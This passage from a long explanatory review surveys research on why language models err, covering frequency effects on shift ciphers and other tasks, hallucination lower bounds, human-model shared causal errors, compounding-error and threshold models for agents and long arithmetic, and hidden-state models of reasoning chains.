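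The wording of the prompt caused some other errors. At shift 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of the correct word, "decision", even though "decision" is much more common. The instructions had mentioned decoding and ciphers, which made related words more likely in the answer. Errors therefore depend on the probability of a word after the whole prompt, which can be quite different from its frequency in general text.

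Rare inputs had less effect, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of shuffled ones in rot-13, but the probability of the input did not significantly affect its accuracy on word reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms.

### Separating rarity from difficulty

The main objection is that rare tasks are often harder, so a model could fail on them because they are difficult rather than because they are rare. For example, lists of 83 items are less common in text than lists of 3, but they are also harder to count. Several of the comparisons by McCoy and colleagues hold difficulty roughly constant.

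| Comparison | What it controls for | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding at shift 3 (common) and shift 2 (rare) | Number of places to count | 76% and 2% |
| Sorting words alphabetically (common) and in reverse (rare) | Items to sort | 80% and 32% |
| Sorting numbers upwards and downwards (similar frequency) | Any extra difficulty of sorting backwards | 82% and 80% |
| Computing (9/5)x + 32 (common) and (7/5)x + 31 (rare) | Type of calculation and the numbers to be output | 44% and 0% |
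| Decoding rot-13 (ordinary output) and encoding it (improbable output) | The operation itself | 51% and 21% |

The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the training text contains many pairs of temperatures that fit it. Decoding can be compared with encoding in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction. Both tasks therefore apply the same function, but only decoding produces English.

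To test counting, the researchers picked numbers that appear in text at least twice as often as nearby numbers, then compared accuracy on lists of those lengths with accuracy on lists of the nearby lengths. The two sets of lists had the same average length, but both models were much more accurate when the correct count was a common number. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on four variants of Pig Latin, a children's word game, that differ only in the syllable added to words that begin with a vowel. Its accuracy in writing them ranged from 23% to 42% and increased with the variant's frequency.

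In some other comparisons, the rarer task may also be harder. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy, but from the second letters with only 3%. It could spell nearly all the words in a separate test, but it may still retrieve first letters more easily. Greater difficulty can hardly explain, however, why GPT-4 failed at shift 2 when it could do shifts 1 and 3. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so they had to estimate frequencies from public collections of text and could not vary the data as Xie and colleagues did with their small artificial dataset.

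### Shift ciphers with a chain of thought

A chain of thought might remove these effects by letting the model apply the rule one letter at a time. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with shift ciphers, where different ways of solving the task would produce different patterns of accuracy.

| Way of working | Predicted accuracy |
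|---|---|
| Following the rule exactly | 100% at every shift |
| Step-by-step work with noise | Lower when a letter needs more steps |
| Memorization | Higher at shifts common in text, especially 13 |
| Favouring probable answers | Higher when the correct answer is a probable word |

The steps in the second row are the operations the model must carry out internally to decode one letter. The model can decode a letter shifted by 25 places by moving it back 25 places or forward one, so the shortest route at shift n has min(n, 26 − n) steps. Shift 13 requires the most steps and is also the most common shift in text. Memorization therefore predicts the highest accuracy at shift 13, where noisy step-by-step work predicts the lowest. Shift 1 is both easy and common, so high accuracy there fits both explanations.

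The test items were seven-letter strings, each made of two tokens. The researchers sorted them into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, gave them. The most probable group contained words such as "mariner", and the least probable contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 decoded 100 strings from each group at all 25 shifts, at temperature zero. Its prompt contained one example, which decoded "fgnl" letter by letter to "stay".

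GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts without a chain of thought, and its average accuracy with one was 32%. It was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and gave it the formula for shifting them, so it could do the arithmetic. It therefore wasn't following the rule exactly when it worked with letters.

GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, with a spike at 13. At shift 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. The spike remained when the prompt supplied each letter's position in the alphabet and the decoding formula, although this help improved GPT-4's overall accuracy.

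Prabhakar and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ log p(input) + β₂ log p(output) + β₃ (frequency of the shift) + β₄ n + β₅ min(n, 26 − n)

The output's probability, the frequency of the shift and both measures of the number of steps had significant effects (each p < 10⁻¹⁵), but the input's probability did not.

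GPT-4's final answers often differed from the letters in its chain, and these cases show that the output's probability affects the step from the chain to the final answer. At shift 13, the letters in the chain spelled the correct string in 16 out of 100 cases for both the most probable and the least probable strings, but the accuracy of the final answers differed greatly between the two groups.

| Strings at shift 13 | Correct answers after 16 correct chains | Correct answers after 84 wrong chains | Total correct |
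|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Least probable | 7 | 19 | 26 |

At this shift, the whole difference between 70% and 26% therefore arose after the model wrote the individual letters. GPT-4 turned wrong letters into a real word when the correct answer was probable, and it often gave a wrong answer after a correct chain when the correct answer was nonsense. It corrected fewer chains at shift 4, where 34 of 74 wrong chains led to the right answer for the most probable strings and 1 of 79 for the least probable. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could sometimes recall a rot-13 decoding directly, which would give it another way to reach the answer.

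Some of the noise was systematic rather than independent and random. At shifts 20 to 23, many of GPT-4's wrong letters were exactly those it would get by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction.

The chain improved GPT-4's accuracy only when it contained the decoded letters. When GPT-4 had to write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about the level without a chain. Wrong letters in the prompt's example made little difference. Hu and colleagues treat the steps in an example as evidence about the task, but here the instruction had already stated the task and the shift, so the example mainly had to show the format.

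### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the original tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model was much more accurate than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

The frequency of the task seemed to matter far less. o1-preview formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. o1-preview then sorted lists better in alphabetical order than in reverse when all the words began with the letter "i". It also did better at shift 13 than at shift 12 when the decoded sentences were improbable, even though shift 12 takes one fewer step.

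Rare tasks could also take o1-preview more work without causing more errors. For example, it wrote far more tokens when forming acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, but its accuracy was almost identical. Measuring only accuracy would miss this effect.

McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining errors. The model may favour probable text while it writes each step, or it may choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look. OpenAI did not show users the model's chains of thought, so the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. Prabhakar and colleagues' results for GPT-4 at shift 13 fit the second explanation better, because the bias there appeared in the final answer and not in the letters.

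These results are from 2024, and newer reasoning models may make far fewer such errors. Studies of letter counting and everyday causal problems offer some evidence about models from 2025 and 2026.

### Facts that no rule can supply

A birthday can't be worked out from a person's name, so a model must have seen it in training. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures that web text mentions most often and 23% of those it mentions least. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on such errors for base models, which have only been pretrained.

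The bound holds if each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers. It depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. This rate estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that was absent from training. The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones a model gets wrong, since it can memorize them. The method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If one in ten of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species she has seen only once, about one in ten of her next sightings should be of a species she has never seen.

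With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any base model under these assumptions satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays m is 364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the responses it considers likely with the probability that these responses have in the training distribution. If the two differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", but this would make it badly calibrated unless the training text did the same.

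Suppose 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, and δ is zero. With a million examples, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million, it implies at least 18%, close to the 20% singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model's error rate can be roughly as low as the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much for large N.

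The result extends a theorem from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That theorem did not include prompts or the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a general form of the theorem's bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence on size with a further assumption about the probabilities of facts.

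The assumption of independent answers excludes most reasoning. The price of 12 pens follows from the price of three, even if the question about 12 pens never appeared in training. Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general inequality that covers reasoning errors. Under this inequality, a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which its own probabilities would misclassify responses as valid or invalid. But applying it requires the misclassification rate, which researchers can no longer get from the singleton rate.

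Kalai and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the word out letter by letter and found one. They attribute V3's error to a poor model of the task, since networks receive text as tokens rather than letters. A chain of thought can correct this kind of error, but it can't produce a birthday that the model never learned. The singleton bound is therefore still relevant to reasoning when a step requires an arbitrary fact.

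Further training can teach a model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

### Shared errors in people and models

If language models make errors because they match patterns in text, we might expect people to do better than the models on problems that require only a simple understanding of cause and effect. Studdiford and Lupyan (*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, 2026) gave 433 short problems about everyday events to 142 people and 46 language models. Each problem had a blank and two possible completions, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In one problem, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". Another version changes one word to put the soup on the table, which makes "colder" the correct answer.

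People were right 71% of the time. Both people and the models did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Across the 22 combinations of problem type and format, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the scores of Gemma-4-12B, the model that matched people best, though its accuracy was only 61%.

The people were not simply guessing. A second group received the problems they had got wrong again later in the session, and people who had failed a problem the first time were considerably more likely to fail it the second time. (The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.)

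Studdiford and Lupyan also tested whether simple text statistics explained the similarity between human and model errors. When they controlled for the average frequency of three-word sequences in each problem and for how improbable the text was under GPT-2, the relationship between human and model accuracy on individual problems hardly changed. Frequency in this narrow sense therefore doesn't account for the shared errors. "Pattern matching" here means more broadly that a response depends on the whole content of a problem and not just its causal structure.

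The researchers looked for such a mechanism by changing either a word that affects the correct answer, such as "North" to "South", or one that doesn't, such as "painting" to "mountain". They then identified the attention heads that responded most to each kind of change. Disabling the heads sensitive to irrelevant content reduced how closely the models' answers matched human ones more than disabling random heads did, while disabling the heads sensitive to the causal relation reduced it less than disabling random ones. The first intervention also hurt the models' performance more, so part of the drop could reflect general damage.

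The experiment is good evidence that content affects the answers of people and many open-weight models in similar ways. It's weaker evidence that either group reasons by matching patterns, partly because some answers marked as wrong are reasonable. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew. The story is incomplete, and people may have sensibly assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew. The models also learned from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up the same assumptions without reasoning the way people do.

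The strongest models in the study made fewer of these errors than people. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 90% of the problems and GPT-5.2 on 87%, and their answers resembled human answers less. The researchers could not inspect these models' attention heads, so the study doesn't show whether the models rely more on causal structure or have learned better patterns.

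## Errors that arise along the chain of reasoning steps

A language model may understand the task and know every rule it needs, and still fail on a long problem because each step carries a small risk of error. Suppose the model gets any one step wrong with probability e, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error spoils the final answer. For a chain of n steps,

accuracy = (1 − e)^n

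With an error rate of e = 1% per step, accuracy is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000 steps. GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers fell as letters took more steps to decode, which is some evidence for this kind of error, although part of the error was systematic.

Under the formula, 63% of attempts at a 100-step problem fail, but the error comes at a different step each time and would usually lead to a different wrong answer. The correct answer would then still be the most common answer across repeated attempts, and majority voting would find it.

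### The half-life of an AI agent

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied this idea to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, often with tools such as a code interpreter. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

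Ord supposes that an agent runs the same risk of failing during every minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

success rate = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the earlier formula with minutes in place of steps. If each step takes a human one minute and the agent fails 1% of steps, T₅₀ is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 minutes. Ord calls T₅₀ the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

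Under the model, the horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of an hour could therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a human less than a minute.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two free parameters instead of one. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He compared the curves by eye and called for a formal statistical test.

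If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original data, METR's estimates were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was much further off, at about 10.7. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes on the same suite of tasks. With a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

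Some of this gap could be noise, because the old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) has since introduced a suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. But even if the true 50% horizon were half the estimate, the ratio would still be above five.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026. Another researcher had fitted a more general curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

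success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes with the length of the task. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon, and a ratio of 10.7 would require k = 0.48. Yet the fitted k for Opus 4.5 was close to that of other agents, which puzzled Ord.

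The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data don't show which curve is right.

### Tasks of mixed difficulty

A falling failure rate may mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. It could also arise because some tasks are harder than others of the same length, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper. For example, a hypothetical agent with a half-life of 15 minutes on a quarter of tasks and 8 hours on the rest would have a falling failure rate overall, even though its failure rate is constant within each task.

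| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 31% | 96% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 92% | 70% |
| 4 hours 41 minutes | 0% | 67% | 50% |

The 50% horizon is 11 times the 80% horizon, about the same ratio as for Opus 4.5. When tasks are short, each extra minute makes the agent fail many more of the hard ones. When tasks are long, it already fails almost all the hard ones, so extra length reduces its success only on the easy ones, where the failure rate per minute is low. The overall failure rate per minute therefore seems to decline as tasks get longer, even though it doesn't decline within any task.

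Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point for the curve that METR fits:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

For this curve, the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. If β is at most 1, meaning the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. The ratio for Opus 4.5 corresponds to β = 0.58. Tasks with rising failure rates could also produce this curve, with a suitable mix of difficulties. Therefore, no amount of data on single attempts can show that the failure rate falls within a task.

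Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two independent attempts at a task of t minutes both succeed is

e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ × 2t)

where λ is the failure rate. This equals the chance that a single attempt succeeds on an equally difficult task of twice the length. The equality holds at every level of difficulty, so it also holds on average, provided that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. In the invented example, the agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks in a single attempt and succeeds twice on 63% of them, which is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the one-hour tasks were all equally hard, it would succeed twice on only 49%.

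More generally, if the failure rate within each task follows a Weibull curve with exponent k, the probability that two attempts at a task of length t both succeed equals the probability that one attempt at a task of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds. Researchers can therefore estimate k by plotting both probabilities against task length and comparing the curves.

Zhao did this with METR's published records of individual attempts. No agent's 95% confidence interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling failure rate. For the five strongest agents in the older data, comparisons between attempts made at different times gave intervals entirely in the range for a rising rate. The newer data are less clear. Only three of the five strong agents with suitable records gave the same result, and none of ten agents did when Zhao restricted the analysis to tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

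These estimates assume that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of difficulties doesn't change with length. The data can't confirm either assumption. An apparent rise in the rate might also mean that difficulty for an agent increases faster than the time a human needs. Zhao's analysis therefore removes the main evidence against a constant rate but doesn't show that the rate is constant. Researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to find out.

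### Repeating the same operation

Varying the length of a task is easier when every step is the same operation. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used three such tasks: replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two numbers with the same number of digits, and multiplying strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z by rules from quantum mechanics while tracking an overall factor such as −1. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet without tools, usually on 100 problems at each length, and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right.

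If errors at each step were independent and equally likely, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. Hou and colleagues rejected an exponential decline for all 19 curves they measured. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed faster than exponentially. The characteristic length at which it collapsed ranged from 7 to 344 symbols, depending on the model and the task. These lengths are far below the amount of text the models can take in, so lack of space cannot explain the collapse.

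Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the collapse either. Averaging over problems with different constant error rates makes accuracy fall more slowly than an exponential as length increases, but here accuracy fell faster.

To describe the collapse, Hou and colleagues let the error rate per step increase with the length N of the whole problem:

accuracy = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

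Here β₀ is the initial error rate and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional step. If α = 1, the model reduces to independent errors. The fitted values of α were between 1.003 and 1.10, but even an α slightly above 1 greatly lowers accuracy on long problems. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02, for example, accuracy is 88% at 50 steps, 49% at 100 and practically zero at 200.

They also propose a mechanism, borrowed from the Ising model in physics, which describes how neighbouring atoms influence each other's magnetic direction. Each position in the output is either correct (s = +1) or wrong (s = −1), and a set of outcomes is more probable if it has a low value of

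E = −Σ over pairs i < j of J_ij × s_i × s_j − h × Σ over positions i of s_i

The parameter h makes correct symbols more likely at every position. A positive J_ij makes positions i and j likely to be right or wrong together, and a negative one makes it likely that one is right and the other wrong. Hou and colleagues draw J_ij at random for every pair. If every J_ij is zero, errors are independent. Otherwise, each new position adds connections to all the earlier ones, and in long strings their combined influence can outweigh h. The model reproduces the general shape of the collapse, but its equations are not derived from how a transformer works, and Hou and colleagues say that the actual mechanism remains unknown.

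### A threshold for accumulated error

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute such a collapse to small errors that build up inside the network and do no harm until they cross a threshold. They assume that the language model behaves like an ideal transformer, which performs a task such as addition perfectly, but with slightly wrong parameters.

Before writing a token, a transformer computes a vector (a list of numbers), and in this simplified account it then picks the token whose own vector lies closest. The error vector is the difference between the vector that the copy computes and the one that the ideal transformer would compute. If the error vector is short, the correct token is still the closest and the output is unaffected. If it is longer than a threshold τ, the network picks a wrong token. The whole answer is therefore correct if the longest error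 vector during the output, ε_max, stays below the threshold:

accuracy = p(|ε_max|² < τ²)

To calculate this probability, Raju and Netrapalli assume that the error can point in q independent directions. They interpret q as roughly the number of wrong tokens that might plausibly replace the right one. The error in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.

The variance depends on the length of the problem, c. When adding two numbers, the network needs to attend only to two digits and a carry at each step, but some of its attention also falls on the other digits. If the c small errors that result are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum has a variance proportional to c. If they all point the same way, their sum is proportional to c and its variance to c². Raju and Netrapalli write

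v = σ² × c^(2α)

where σ sets the size of the individual errors. In this formula α is 1/2 for independent errors and 1 for fully correlated ones, and has nothing to do with the growth factor of Hou and colleagues. They choose α = 1 because these tasks use only a few different tokens, so the same error can recur many times.

The squared length of ε_max, divided by v, is a sum of q squared standard normal variables, which statisticians call a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom. If r = qσ²/τ², which acts as a noise rate, the accuracy is

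accuracy = p(χ²_q < q / (r × c²)) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ(a, x) is the integral of t^(a−1) × e^(−t) from 0 to x. The formula has only two free parameters, q and r, and both depend on the language model and the prompt.

For q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

The table compares the result for r = 0.0001 with the result for independent step errors, where the step error rate is set so that the two agree at c = 100.

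| Length c | Threshold formula | Independent step errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The threshold makes errors much less likely on short problems and much more likely on problems beyond the critical length. The network in effect corrects its small errors whenever it writes a token, because choosing the closest token discards the deviation. Raju and Netrapalli consider this an advantage of reasoning in words over reasoning entirely in internal vectors.

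For very long problems, accuracy falls as a power of c, which is eventually slower than exponential decay. The paper's main text gives this power as c^(−2αq), but the expansion in its appendix gives c^(−αq), which agrees with the formula. In the example, where α = 1 and q = 2, accuracy should fall by a factor approaching four each time the length doubles, whereas the main text's exponent would make that factor approach sixteen. The example's accuracy falls from 0.22 at c = 200 to 0.06 at c = 400, which is consistent with the appendix. The two curves in the example cross again at about c = 1,000, where accuracy is 1%.

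The threshold formula also has different implications for repeated attempts than independent step errors do. Its probabilities are over the choice of problem. The error vector is fixed for any one problem, and Raju and Netrapalli state that temperature plays no role in their analysis. Taken literally, this means that a model that gets a particular sum wrong should get it wrong again on the next attempt. Real attempts can differ because the model writes a different chain of thought each time, which the theory leaves out.

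### Testing the threshold formula

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning enabled. They used about 200,000 different prompts, typically 200 for each model at each length. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a series of linear transformations to a number, finding the best subsequence of a list, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, adding decimal numbers with and without a prescribed method, adding binary numbers, and multiplying a long number by 7,869. In their example of a typical error, a model adds two ten-digit numbers and gives 12556479065 instead of 12556479605.

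The formula fitted nearly all the results well, with some smaller deviations, such as overestimating Flash's accuracy on short lists. The assumption that errors occur independently at each output token did not fit well, in agreement with Hou and colleagues.

The exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the formula failed completely. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, so no single ideal transformer could describe it. To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed one method, which was to split each number into a list of digits, work through the lists and write down the intermediate results. Pro's accuracy then matched the formula's curve. This supports their explanation but doesn't confirm it, since they did not check which methods Pro had used with the original prompt. It also shows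 that the formula applies only when a model sticks to one procedure, which researchers can't assume.

Another prompt tested the idea that stray attention causes the errors. It told Flash to turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. Each digit then has a label showing its place. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. Clearer labels may have focused Flash's attention, as the theory predicts, but the prompt also changed the method of calculation.

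The fits are weaker evidence for the details of the theory. Averaged over all models and tasks, α = 1/2 fitted the data as well as α = 1, and the best value was 0.74, so the results don't show whether the internal errors are correlated. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which they find easier to interpret. But it is also doubtful that q is a number of plausible wrong tokens. On the linear transformations, where every number lies between −9 and 9, the fitted q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Pro. The theory allows q to vary between models, but it doesn't explain why Flash should have about 14 plausible wrong tokens and Pro only one.

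Hou and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared four formulas for the collapse and found that all four fitted about equally well. A stretched exponential, which has the same form as the Weibull curve for agents, was best on 14 of the 19 curves, their own formula on 3, and a logistic curve on 2. They could rule out independent errors by a wide margin but could not say which alternative was correct, so a good fit to a collapsing curve is not enough to identify the mechanism.

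*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers, writing the sum from left to right. To write each digit, the model has to work out in advance the carry from the columns to the right. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add to 14 and the units to 11, so they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1.

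Wen and colleagues found that the network's activity varied smoothly with this quantity, which they call the carry potential. They propose that the network estimates it with normally distributed noise and then rounds down. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), a potential of 1.51 would almost always give the right carry, but a potential of 1.95 would be estimated above 2, giving the wrong carry, 31% of the time. The network's errors were mostly off by one and concentrated where the potential was close to a whole number, as this account predicts.

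This supports the general picture of noise and a threshold. However, the threshold here applies to one particular quantity used when adding numbers, and the experiment provides little evidence about how noise grows over a long chain of thought.

### Noise or a failure of reasoning

Raju and Netrapalli use their results to dispute two earlier explanations of why accuracy collapses on long problems. By their account, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) argued that transformers cannot compute functions made up of many simpler ones, and *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) argued that language models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

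One objection to Dziri and colleagues is that a chain of thought provably increases what a transformer can compute. Linear transformations, the best-subsequence problem and multiplication all require a model to combine simple functions, but accuracy on them declined along the same curve as accuracy on reversing a list, which suggests a common cause.

They challenged Shojaee and colleagues by repeating the Tower of Hanoi test in a form that requires no planning. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their prompt gave the model a rule for which disk to move at each turn, which is to write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the player moves the third-smallest disk. They also labelled the disks at random so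 that the model could not recite a memorised solution. The models still failed when they had to list many moves.

The experiment shows that accuracy can collapse even when a model only has to follow instructions, so a collapse alone is poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. In the original experiment, the models had to find the solution themselves, and they might have failed because of noise or because they stopped reasoning. All eight tasks also repeat a simple operation on a few kinds of token. Most reasoning problems require different operations at different steps and have no obvious measure of length to put into the formula.

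### Chains that enter a failure state

In the threshold formula, the risk of failure depends only on length, but in practice it may also depend on earlier steps in the chain of thought. If a model working on the pen question writes early on that two pens cost £3, it can carry out every later step correctly and still give the wrong answer, £18.

One way to represent this is to assume that a chain is in one of two hidden states, sound or faulty. At each step, a sound chain becomes faulty with probability f and a faulty one recovers with probability g. The probability that the chain is sound after n steps is

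p(sound) = g/(f + g) + (f/(f + g)) × (1 − f − g)^n

If f = 2% and recovery is impossible, this becomes 0.98^n, or 36% after 50 steps. Independent step errors give the same accuracy, so a graph of accuracy against length looks the same in both cases. The two cases differ only in the individual steps. With independent errors, a chain of 50 steps contains one wrong step on average, and the step after a mistake is as reliable as any other. Without recovery, every step after the first mistake is wrong.

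If a faulty chain recovers with probability g = 8%, accuracy levels off at 80% however long the chain gets. Ord suggested that such recovery might explain why people did better on long tasks than his model predicts. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. If the failure rate were constant, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. He noted that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

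The true state of a chain is hidden, so researchers infer it from evidence about each step. In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, the kind of process that Xie and colleagues used for tasks. Here the hidden state is whether a step is correct, and the evidence is a confidence score for each step. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* also treats the truth of each step as a latent variable.

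In an invented example, a three-step chain starts out sound, has a 10% chance of becoming faulty at each step and, once faulty, never recovers. A checker approves 90% of sound steps and 60% of faulty ones. It approves the first step, rejects the second and approves the third. Judged on its own, with a prior of 0.9, the third step has a 93% chance of being sound. Taking the whole sequence into account lowers this to 61%, because the checker rejected the second step and an error there would make the third faulty too. The approval of the third step also raises the probability that the second was sound, from 56% to 65%.

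Saravanakumar and colleagues tested their method on the GSM8K and MATH sets of mathematics problems. They report that it reduced calibration error, the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 76% compared with the best simpler method. Using the inferred probabilities to decide where the model should reconsider its work improved accuracy by 14.7 percentage points with twice the token budget, though some of that gain may come from the extra computation. The better calibration is evidence that errors at different steps depend on each other, but it doesn't show that the network itself has a sound and a faulty state.

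Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, looked for hidden states in the internal activity of eight open-weight models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. They recorded the activity of the final layer at the end of each sentence in a chain of thought. Their data contained about 9,800 chains with 40,000 transitions from one sentence to the next, covering seven benchmarks according to the abstract but eight according to the data description.

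The activity at each point is a list of thousands of numbers, so they reduced it to 40 dimensions, which preserved about half of the variance. They first tried to predict the activity after each sentence from the activity before it, using one linear equation for all the data. This explained 51% of the variance. The remaining errors fell into clusters, which suggested that the equation should change from time to time. In their final model, a chain is always in one of four hidden regimes:

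h_(t+1) = h_t + V × (M_z × Vᵀ × h_t + b_z) + noise_z

Here h_t is the activity after sentence t, V converts between the full activity and the 40 dimensions, and z is the current regime. Each regime has its own matrix M_z, offset b_z and noise level, and the chain switches between regimes with fixed probabilities.

This model explained 68% of the variance in chains it had not been fitted to. Switching between regimes improves the predictions. In a separate comparison that used the same 40 dimensions throughout, the share of variance explained fell from 74% with four regimes to 58% with one. The regimes are not universal, however. A model fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K explained 73% of the variance for that network and task, 65% for the same network on another benchmark, and 48% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

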